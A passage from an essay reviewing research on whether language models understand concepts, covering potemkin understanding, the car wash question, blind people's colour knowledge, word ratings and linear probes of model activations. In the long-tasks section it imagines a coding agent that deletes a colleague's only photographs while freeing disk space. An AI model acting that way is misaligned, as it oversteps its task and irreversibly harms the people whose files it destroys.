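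In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande problems so that the missing word came last, and every model did worse overall. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%. A reader who has grasped the situation should not be so sensitive to wording. But some of the drop may come from a change in scoring that the paraphrases required. For the originals, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence after each option, while for the paraphrases they compared the probabilities of the options themselves.

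### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Teachers rely on this when they test a whole subject with a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests work because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a question or two will expose it.

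They put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept gives each relevant piece of text the value 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any interpretation a person might have that agrees with *f*\* on *S* is *f*\*. A system has potemkin understanding if

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*.

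A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept when it correctly answers questions that would prove understanding in a person, but makes mistakes with the same concept elsewhere. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

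Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed about 40% of the time when producing or editing an example, and about 27% of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports the second rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the result of guessing, which is wrong half the time.

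This is roughly what Dreyfus would expect of a system that has learned the sentences without the skill. But the models had much of the skill, and some failures may have narrower causes. For example, a language model receives tokens rather than sounds, which may explain a bad rhyme better than a lack of human concerns does.

The argument also depends on people doing much better on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with scores from human participants. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story. To meet the objection that a definition is too easy a keystone, the researchers simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition. This only modestly improved the models' results on further questions.

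A second, automatic procedure had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them and mark the answers. The failure rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. But their method counts every slip as a misunderstanding. In their illustration, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would hesitate over that question too. The models in the study are also several generations old, so its figures are poor evidence about current ones.

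### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026 a question about a car wash became popular online. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon post. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

This is close to a fair test of the empirical claim because the situation is ordinary, the question does not mention the fact that matters, and there is one sensible answer. But people shared it because models failed it, so it can't show how often models fail such questions.

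*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a more systematic test of seven models that added two errands, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. Six of the models together answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

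The experimenters also varied the distance and compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, the distance to the car wash should not affect its answer. In all seven models, it affected the answer about as much as the distance to the coffee shop did. The purpose of the trip made driving more probable by a roughly constant amount but did not determine the answer, even for GPT-OSS-120B. The models treated the purpose as one consideration among several, whereas a driver would see it as decisive.

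The model fails to see what is relevant, but it doesn't necessarily lack the knowledge. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when given a short prompt that structured its reasoning. With the same prompt inside longer instructions written for a working product, the model passed 6 of 20 trials with one set of instructions and none of 20 with another. The original study grew out of an interview-coaching system called InterviewMate, and the exact rates may not carry over to other prompts. Sonnet 4.6 had no body or car in any of the trials, so the lack of them can't explain why it passed some and failed others. Dreyfus could fairly reply that a human driver would get this right without a special prompt.

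### Long tasks

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any collection of small, similar problems can test common sense adequately. They suggest larger tasks, such as carrying out an unfamiliar job from verbal instructions. Because what is relevant changes as the work goes on, these tasks also test more directly what Dreyfus said machines could not do.

Suppose a coding agent has to let an online shop accept payment in euros. It first needs to find where the site displays prices. Once it has changed them, it matters that the refund program still assumes dollars and that last year's invoices must stay as they are. The programs Dreyfus criticised had to work out their situation afresh at every step. A language model working as an agent has a record of its recent steps in its input, which attention can draw on. Finishing a long and unfamiliar job this way is stronger evidence against the empirical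 claim than resolving a pronoun, because the agent's own steps keep creating situations that no practice problem contained.

A growing record may also cause trouble if additional text can crowd out what matters, as it did in the trials with Sonnet 4.6. The length of a task is a poor measure of the background it requires. Checking ten thousand addresses takes a person days but needs little judgement, while the car wash takes only a moment's thought. Software is also a favourable domain because, if the agent forgets about refunds, a test may fail and the error message may identify the right file.

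Nothing of the kind happens when an agent goes beyond what it was supposed to do. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a shared computer might delete the only copy of a colleague's photographs. It would have followed the instruction, and no test would fail. A new employee would probably have asked first. Unlike SHRDLU, a language model can explain at length why one shouldn't delete other people's files, but it may not apply this knowledge when nobody has mentioned ownership. A mistake like this would be evidence for the empirical claim, but it would not show that the cause was a lack of human concerns. Training that rewards finishing tasks could have the same effect, and people also exceed their authority even though they have human concerns.

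### Success by other means

In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the creators of the Winograd challenge whether solving it would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. When systems later solved it, the creators were not convinced. Kocijan and colleagues explain that a machine does not have to do a task the way people do.

For the empirical claim, a program's method matters only if it fails on new cases. Bar-Hillel predicted that no program would choose the right kind of pen, and a program that reliably makes such choices refutes him, whatever its method. But a correct answer to his own example would now prove almost nothing, because the sentence and its explanation have been in print since 1960. Gevers and colleagues report that one large collection of training text contains 58% of Levesque's sentences. They found that memorisation had little effect on WinoGrande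 scores, so such overlap doesn't always matter, but testers can't assume it is harmless. The car wash question has become equally well known, so a model that now answers "drive" should also be tested on errands that nobody has discussed online.

The evidence supports only a much weaker version of Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus's empirical claim. Systems without human needs or bodies can use a great deal of everyday background, but the models in these studies did so unreliably, especially when a prominent detail was misleading.

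The models' successes do not refute the constitutive claim, and their failures give it little support, because people can make similar mistakes about things they understand. For example, a man who sets off for the car wash on foot and remembers his car halfway there understood what a car wash is the whole time.

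## Comparisons with people, including people born blind

People born blind are the best-studied example of speakers who lack part of the usual background. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Aristotle claimed that nobody can think without mental images, and many sighted people find this obvious. If he was right, someone who has never seen should have a poor grasp of the words "red" or "flamingo".

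### What people born blind know about appearance

Blind children use words such as "look", "see" and "red" appropriately from an early age, and they develop grammar on the same timetable as sighted children. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that they know fewer words for things people see but never touch, such as "moon" and "flag". Adults do not speak to blind and sighted children in systematically different ways, so blind children do not seem to depend on special explanations.

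Blind adults know more about colour than how to use the words correctly. Sighted people judge red to be more like orange than like green, and *Colour envisioned* (Saysani, Corballis and Corballis, 2018) found that blind people make similar judgements about how alike colours are. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) points out that colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing, so language is the likely source of this knowledge.

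Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two sighted groups of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed on much of this, and disagreed most about colour. On size, for example, both thought elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants thought bears are larger than cows.

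Kim and her colleagues concluded from this that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can work out that it has feathers, but not that it is pink. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others tell them, they should know colour best, because sighted people find it the easiest feature to describe.

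Other studies of colour support this explanation. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier research all the sighted participants, but only half of the blind ones, called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Yet both groups think two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. People can work this out because a stop sign has to be easy to recognise, while a car works equally well in any colour. John Locke expected roughly the opposite. According to the abstract reproduced in Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, he thought blind people might learn arbitrary facts about colour without understanding it.

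To test inference directly, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects formed pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours helped one object to do its job but not the other. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two people or groups place the same *n* items. When there are no ties, it is

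ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If two people rank four objects identically except that they swap the last two, Σ *d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

The average correlation between a blind participant and a separate group of sighted people was 0.59, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. Blind people also rely on testimony. Most of them know that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer. But testimony alone would not explain how they judge objects that nobody has described to them.

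The remaining differences between blind and sighted people are mostly in the details. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups agreed less when judging how similar two birds or mammals are than when judging two places. The study suggests that sighted city-dwellers rely heavily on looks when they compare animals, whereas experts rely more on behaviour and habitat. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people acted out animals less often than sighted people did, but the groups did not differ in this way for objects that people handle, such as a banana, which both might mime peeling.

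Brain imaging suggests that people can store the same fact in more than one way. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared how the brains of blind and sighted people encode the colours of familiar objects. Some regions, including parts of the visual system, encoded this knowledge only in sighted people, while a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe encoded it in both groups. *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) found object-colour knowledge in monkeys, which suggests that seeing can be enough to acquire it without language. When a blind and a sighted speaker agree that strawberries are red, they may rely partly on the same kind of knowledge, although the sighted speaker also has another kind. The scans cannot show whether this second kind of knowledge is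 part of what "red" means.

### Ratings by people and by models

Psychologists often study the sensory side of meaning by asking people to rate words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared existing human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings by two OpenAI models and two Google models. The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Six measured how much people experience the thing a word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with different parts of the body. The other seven were not tied to a particular sense or movement.

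The table gives Spearman correlations between the average human rating and the average rating by each OpenAI model. The last three rows come from an earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concrete or abstract | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Exciting or calming | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 |
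| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 also reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. Human raters differ, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with one another. They found no evidence that GPT-4 did worse on any of the seven general dimensions, four of the six senses or two of the five kinds of movement. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement.

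Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. Knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, or people may seldom write about it. A roofer might mention that he nailed down a batten but would rarely describe how he placed his feet. If the second explanation is right, the models lacked information that a better description might have supplied.

The models also answered a slightly different question than the people did. When the researchers asked how far "you" experience something, the model replied that it had no body, so they asked how far "human beings" do. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can report what people experience, not whether it experiences anything itself. A person could also do well on such a test about a sense she lacks.

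### The effect of training on images

Xu and colleagues thought that images had helped, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the dimensions most closely related to sight. The strength of a dimension's relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in these gains, but only 26% when they compared Google's Gemini with its text-only predecessor, PaLM.

This is weak evidence for an effect of images. GPT-3.5 had done badly on sight and imageability, which left more room for improvement there than on "good or bad", where it had already reached 0.90. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, many of which OpenAI has not disclosed. The researchers report that DeepSeek-V3, a model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their general pattern, but it also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

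*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) compared models that take images with matching text-only models on sensory contrasts. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%, and the models that take images did no better than their text-only counterparts, and sometimes did worse.

Training on the ratings themselves works much better. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. Before this training, the model's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although it accepts images. Afterwards, its correlation with people exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its ratings of English words, so it had done more than memorize a list. But training on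 questions and answers about the senses barely improved its ratings.

Nobody tested GPT-4o-mini with a sense of touch or legs, so a low score doesn't show that only a body could supply what is missing. A model might also score high without having what a body gives a person.

### What comes to mind without a prompt

More recent models do better on ratings, but a different task shows a large gap. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better, though ratings on sensory dimensions still lagged.

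The researchers also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the responses to 293 nouns into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. A second experiment with other words and categories gave 0.33 and 0.91. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably better.

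The ceiling of 0.97 applies to averages over groups, so a single person would fall short of it too. The first experiment also compared models' English responses with people's responses to German words, though the second experiment suggests that translation was not the main cause of the gap. The models can evidently report that a word relates to feelings when asked, but they mention feelings less often than people do when unprompted. The car wash question revealed a similar weakness, since models did not always use the information they had about what a car wash is for.

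Unlike the car wash question, this task has no right answer. A nurse and a soldier may list quite different things for "duty" even though both understand the word. A model that lists "obligation" and "responsibility" has answered differently from most people, but it has not made a mistake about what duty is.

### Where the analogy with blind people fails

People born blind can learn about colour from language, so a language model might seem like a person who lacks all the other senses too. Hauptman and colleagues also gave their task to GPT-4. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individual participants, both blind and sighted, and it also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. The differences between its estimates within each pair of objects correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23).

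They describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues count it among the models trained on images. Its high scores on sight and imageability could be due to images only if it was trained on them, in which case it can't show what language alone provides.

GPT-4 and blind people have different strengths. GPT-4 correctly gives the colour of aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, while many blind people don't know that bananas are yellow. People cannot memorise the colours of thousands of things they never see, so they have to infer many of them, whereas a model can rely much more on memory. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. When asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 explained that "most I've seen" have a base colour and black text, a phrase that is natural for a sighted writer but that a blind participant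 would be unlikely to use.

It is also a mistake to infer from blind people's understanding of words that a system with no senses could understand them, because blind people still have other senses. They can learn the shape of a cup by touch and hear how far away a car is. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* asked blind and sighted people to rate words on six senses, and suggests that touch makes up for some of what sight would contribute.

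The studies are evidence against any theory that ties each word to a particular sense, such as sight, so that nobody could understand "red" without having seen it. They are compatible with the weaker theory that seeing red adds something to a person's understanding, since blind and sighted people do differ in some details.

The comparison with blind people does not refute Dreyfus's argument either, because he did not claim that understanding requires sight. A person born blind gets hungry, shelters from the rain and can feel embarrassed in front of friends. She grows up among people who use hammers, and may use one herself. Her inference about the fairy-tale book illustrates what Heidegger called significance, since she works out how the book looks from what it is for and whom it is for. But GPT-4 drew the same distinction between the book and the manual, so a system can learn at least this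 much about purposes from its training data.

### What a closer test would have to vary

A test of Dreyfus's claim would have to remove purposes and a shared life while keeping the language. Nobody can do this with people, because they all have needs and depend on others. Researchers could ask people who have never had the use of their hands about "hammer" and "grip", or people who have never felt pain about "ache". These cases are closer to Dreyfus's concerns than colour is, but each removes only one part of the background.

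Researchers could train four models of the same design on the same text. One would receive only the text, another would also receive images, and a third would control a robot. The fourth would control a robot that had to keep itself charged and undamaged to keep working. The amount of text should be close to what a child hears, because an enormous amount might make up for what the text-only model lacks. The researchers would then test all four on unfamiliar everyday requests, such as what to do about a hammer that is too heavy. They would have to keep people's answers to such tests out of the training data, as Wu and colleagues' results show.

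If only the fourth model did well, that would support the claim that a system needs something like needs of its own to learn from as much language as a person encounters. If the first did just as well, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Neither result would settle whether caring is a condition of understanding, as Haugeland thought, and his followers could fairly doubt that a robot that recharges its battery cares about anything.

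## What can be read from a model's internal states

Very different internal states can produce the same ratings and lists of associations. GPT-4 might rate "red" as a visual word because its activations for "red" resemble those for other colours, or because its training text contained similar ratings. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the activations directly, usually with a probe.

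### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

prediction = W · h + b,

where *h* is the activation, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose, with invented figures and only three numbers per activation, that the name "Oslo" produces *h* = (1.5, −0.5, 2). If a probe for latitude has *W* = (20, 10, 12) and *b* = 5, its prediction is 30 − 5 + 24 + 5 = 54. It puts Oslo at 54° north, while the city is really at about 60°.

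To find *W* and *b*, researchers run the language model on thousands of place names and record an activation for each. They then choose the values that make the squared errors on the known latitudes as small as possible. The language model itself does not change. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a probe has enough weights to memorise many of its examples. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and score the probe on places they left out of its training. The usual score is

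R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is a place's true latitude, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average of the true latitudes. Take Oslo at 60°, Cairo at 30° and Kampala at 0°, with predictions of 54°, 33° and 3°. The squared errors add up to 54 and the squared distances from the average to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 54/1,800 = 0.97. A probe that gave the average latitude for every city would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

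A sufficiently complicated probe might produce the right answer from almost any input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that researchers therefore restrict probes to simple functions. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check, the control task, in which researchers reassign the labels at random, so that Oslo might get Lima's latitude, and retrain the probe. A good score would then show that the probe can memorise, since the activations have no real connection with the new labels. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones.

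### Colours and directions

Blind people's judgements of how alike colours are suggest that language carries some of the structure of colour. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for that structure in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. Each sample had a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They put the colour words into the same sentences, recorded the activations and trained linear probes to predict the positions from the activations. For the control task, they shuffled the samples' positions at random.

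Selectivity reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. A second test used no trained probe and compared which colours were close together in each of the two spaces. The match was weaker but better than chance. In both spaces, for example, "violet" was close to "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black".

However, tables of how often each colour word occurs near other words reached a selectivity of 0.70 to 0.72. Abdou and colleagues write that the language models did much better than such simple methods, but on this measure the advantage is small. A Stanford student report by Xu and Chung later found that activations from newer models matched the structure of colour no better than fixed word vectors did, except in the largest model, Llama3-70B-Instruct. So the main result has held up, but it largely shows that text itself contains information about how colours relate to each other.

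Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used prompts instead of probes to test whether a model can connect such a structure to something outside it. They showed GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models a series of grids, each made of zeros with a single 1 and labelled with a word for the 1's position, such as "north". Each model then had to label a new grid.

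Since web pages contain plenty of grids and colour codes, a model might remember the right labels. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds, which made every label wrong but kept the relations between the labels. For example, someone who is wrongly told that east is north will conclude that west is south, because she relies on how the directions are related. In a random world, the labels had no consistent relation to one another.

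Given examples of all eight compass directions, GPT-3 labelled 43% of new grids correctly in the original world, 46% in the rotated worlds and 18% in the random one. In a harder test, the prompt showed only some of the directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name others, such as south and west. It scored 30%, 29% and 8% respectively. Guessing among the eight words would score 13%. For colours, which the prompts gave as numerical codes, it scored 23%, 21% and 11%. The GPT-2 models mostly did no better on directions than guessing.

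These scores are low, even though the scoring was generous and counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But rotation made almost no difference, so GPT-3 was not just recalling labels. A learner with only a dictionary couldn't work out which way north is, because the relations between "north", "south", "east" and "west" fit a rotated compass as well as a real one. A few examples can show which way north is, and GPT-3 could sometimes extend them to words it had not been shown. But the examples were themselves text, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that much of what people see and feel is hard to put into text.

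*Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) extended this line of work to perceptual qualities such as taste, with partial success. After further training, BERT models a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the largest GPT-3 model did as well or better, so such results may not require a very large model.

### Places and dates

The best-known probing study of this kind is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran Meta's Llama 2 models on the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and trained linear probes to predict where each place is and when each person died. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of them obscure. More complicated probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark took these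 results as evidence that models learn more coherent representations of the real world than "superficial statistics".

They also pointed out that a probe could itself supply the information it seems to find in the model. Suppose an activation contains three numbers that are 1 or 0 depending on whether a place is in Norway, Egypt or Uganda. A probe with *W* = (62, 27, 1) and *b* = 0 would put every Norwegian place at 62° north and every Egyptian one at 27°. It would score very well, but the activation would contain only each place's country. The probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels.

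To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without places from a given country, then used them to predict where that country's places were. The predictions got worse but stayed well above chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

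Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, added a control that the original study lacked by training the same kind of probe on the fixed word vectors of earlier systems, which reflect only which words occur together. He averaged the vectors for names of several words. Since many places and people share a name, he also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. A simple training procedure derives each article's vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares these vectors with the activations of Llama 2's smallest version and of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. The errors are medians.

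| What the probe reads | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Error for places | Year of death R² | Error for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Fixed vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Activation of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Activation of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

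Barenholtz also examined which words made these predictions possible. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. None of these words gives a location, but together they help sort places into regions.

Llama 2 does better than the fixed vectors, mostly because it more often gets the country right. Always guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for the averaged word vectors. Llama 2 therefore has some finer geographical information, but much less than one would expect from an R² of 0.9. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the probes for every model and every kind of vector did worse than always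 guessing the average position of the missing places.

That last test is severe, because a probe might fail on a new continent even if the model had a good map in unfamiliar coordinates. The Wikipedia vectors also had an advantage, since somebody had already identified which Paris or which Cleopatra was meant. Barenholtz's results show that a high R² is not enough to establish that a language model has an internal map, though he does not claim that language models lack one.

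Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text yields such maps at all. They assume that the probability of two words occurring near each other is

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ C(*d*),

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, *d* is the distance in time or space between the things they name, and C is a function of that distance. In text, for instance, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such text follow sine and cosine waves. For month number *m*, the two largest components are proportional to cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12), so the months form a circle on which December is next to January. They found these circles both in word vectors and in the activations of large language models.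 *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar result for longitude, which also returns to its starting point.

The months still largely formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words, such as "snow" and "harvest", also varies with the time of year, and this keeps the months arranged in a circle. A holist would expect this, since the position of "January" depends on its relations to much of the vocabulary, not just the other eleven months.

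### What things are for

A map of cities has little to do with Heidegger's web of significance. To test whether a model represents anything like that web, researchers would have to look for what a hammer is for, what someone can do with it and why she would want to. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that a thing allows. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that language models learn many affordances because people write about them, but leaves open whether a chair is meaningful to the model.

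Early work suggested that models learn what objects are used for more easily from text than what they look like. Abdou and colleagues cite a 2019 study of whether models encode both that oranges are round and that people can eat them, and 2020 research which found that models captured the functions of things better than their look or feel. This counts against the expectation that a system without a body would do worst on uses. People often write about hammering nails but seldom mention that a hammer is hard.

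More recent research on what objects can be used for has mostly tested models' answers, not their activations. In *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), people and models had to work out which objects could serve a purpose. In one item, the suitable object was a wig, from a set that included laundry detergent and a bucket. When prompted to reason in steps, GPT-4o did about as well as people in the standard version, but people did better than both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 when there were distractors. *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, on pictures of objects with parts to push, pull or lift. The models had to choose the part themselves in one condition, and the researchers named it in another. The study traces the models' difficulty to finding the right part, not to knowing what to do with it.

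A probe for uses would need a baseline like Barenholtz's. *Proposition of Affordance-Driven Environment Recognition Framework Using Symbol Networks* (2025) linked objects to actions by how often the words occur together. This simple network suggested different actions for an apple depending on what other objects were present. A probe that reads "for hammering" from the activation for "hammer" would therefore show very little.

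A better experiment would keep the object the same and vary the job. The model would read that a roofer has only tiny nails left and picks up a heavy hammer, or that he has thick battens to fix and picks up the same hammer. The fixed vector for "hammer" is identical in both cases, but the activation can differ. Researchers would train the probe to predict whether the tool suits the job, using hammers and saws, and test it on ladders and ropes. They would also have to train a probe on the average of the fixed vectors for the whole passage, to check whether the surrounding words alone are enough to make the prediction. The same design could test whether the activations carry information about the roofer's goal, such as finishing before the rain or not waking the neighbours. Researchers have already used probes to read what a character in a story believes.

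Research on emotions shows why the second baseline matters. Sofroniew and colleagues identified emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that Claude had also written, under instructions not to name the emotion. Barenholtz took stories that another model had written under the same instructions and averaged the fixed vectors of the words in each one. From these averages, he could pick the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing. So if a probe detected embarrassment in Haugeland's story about the rat, it might be responding to little more than mentions of jeans, passers-by and applause.

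### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, because the ripples depend on which letters went in, but the pond does not represent the word. Similarly, an activation for "Oslo" might carry information about the city's latitude only because it carries a lot of information about the words that tend to appear near the name.

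There is some reason to expect a language model to use such information, because training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and latitude helps to predict whether an article about a city will mention snow. But training also leaves information in the activations that the model doesn't use. When someone asks whether to pack a coat for Oslo, a probe doesn't show whether the model relies on the city's latitude or on having read that Oslo is cold. A probe might also find the purpose of a car wash in the activations of a model that recommends walking there to get a car washed.

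Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models can have a form of conceptual understanding. But they also accept that an internal state which merely correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge may not represent it. By their criteria, the state must also help cause what the model writes about the bridge, and the model's success must depend on that state. Only experiments that change the activations can establish this.

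### What this means for holism

The probing results are encouraging for a theoretical holist, who takes the whole to consist of beliefs. Text preserves a good deal of how colours, months, cities and periods of history are related, and language models pick up at least part of it. Information about which words go together contains much of the information about how the things those words name are arranged, so it is no longer plausible that a system trained on words could learn only the word patterns and nothing about the arrangement.

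A map recovered from words doesn't by itself show that the words are connected to the things they describe. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study in which Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh recovered the layout of Middle-earth, a fictional place, from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. For a real city like Oslo, the connection has to come from something else, such as the travellers and surveyors whose reports ended up in the text.

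The results are also compatible with Heidegger's objection that formalising significance levels off its relations. A linear probe does this because its output has the same form, W · h + b, whether the target is a latitude or a purpose. Even a perfect probe score would not show that anything is for the model's sake.

A probe for goals also doesn't show by itself that a model has goals of its own, because the goals it detects when the model processes a story about a roofer are the roofer's. Readers can likewise reliably learn about a politician's ambitions from her biography, even though the book has none.

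## What happens when internal states are changed

Because a probe can find information that a network never uses, researchers also change activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. A changed output proves little by itself, since almost any damage to a network alters its output. Researchers therefore have to predict how the output should change if the activation represents what they think it does. For example, if a model uses an internal representation of Oslo's latitude, lowering that latitude should make "snow" less probable in a sentence about the city without affecting the grammar. Researchers also need to make random changes of the same size and check that these don't have the same effect.

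### Othello-GPT

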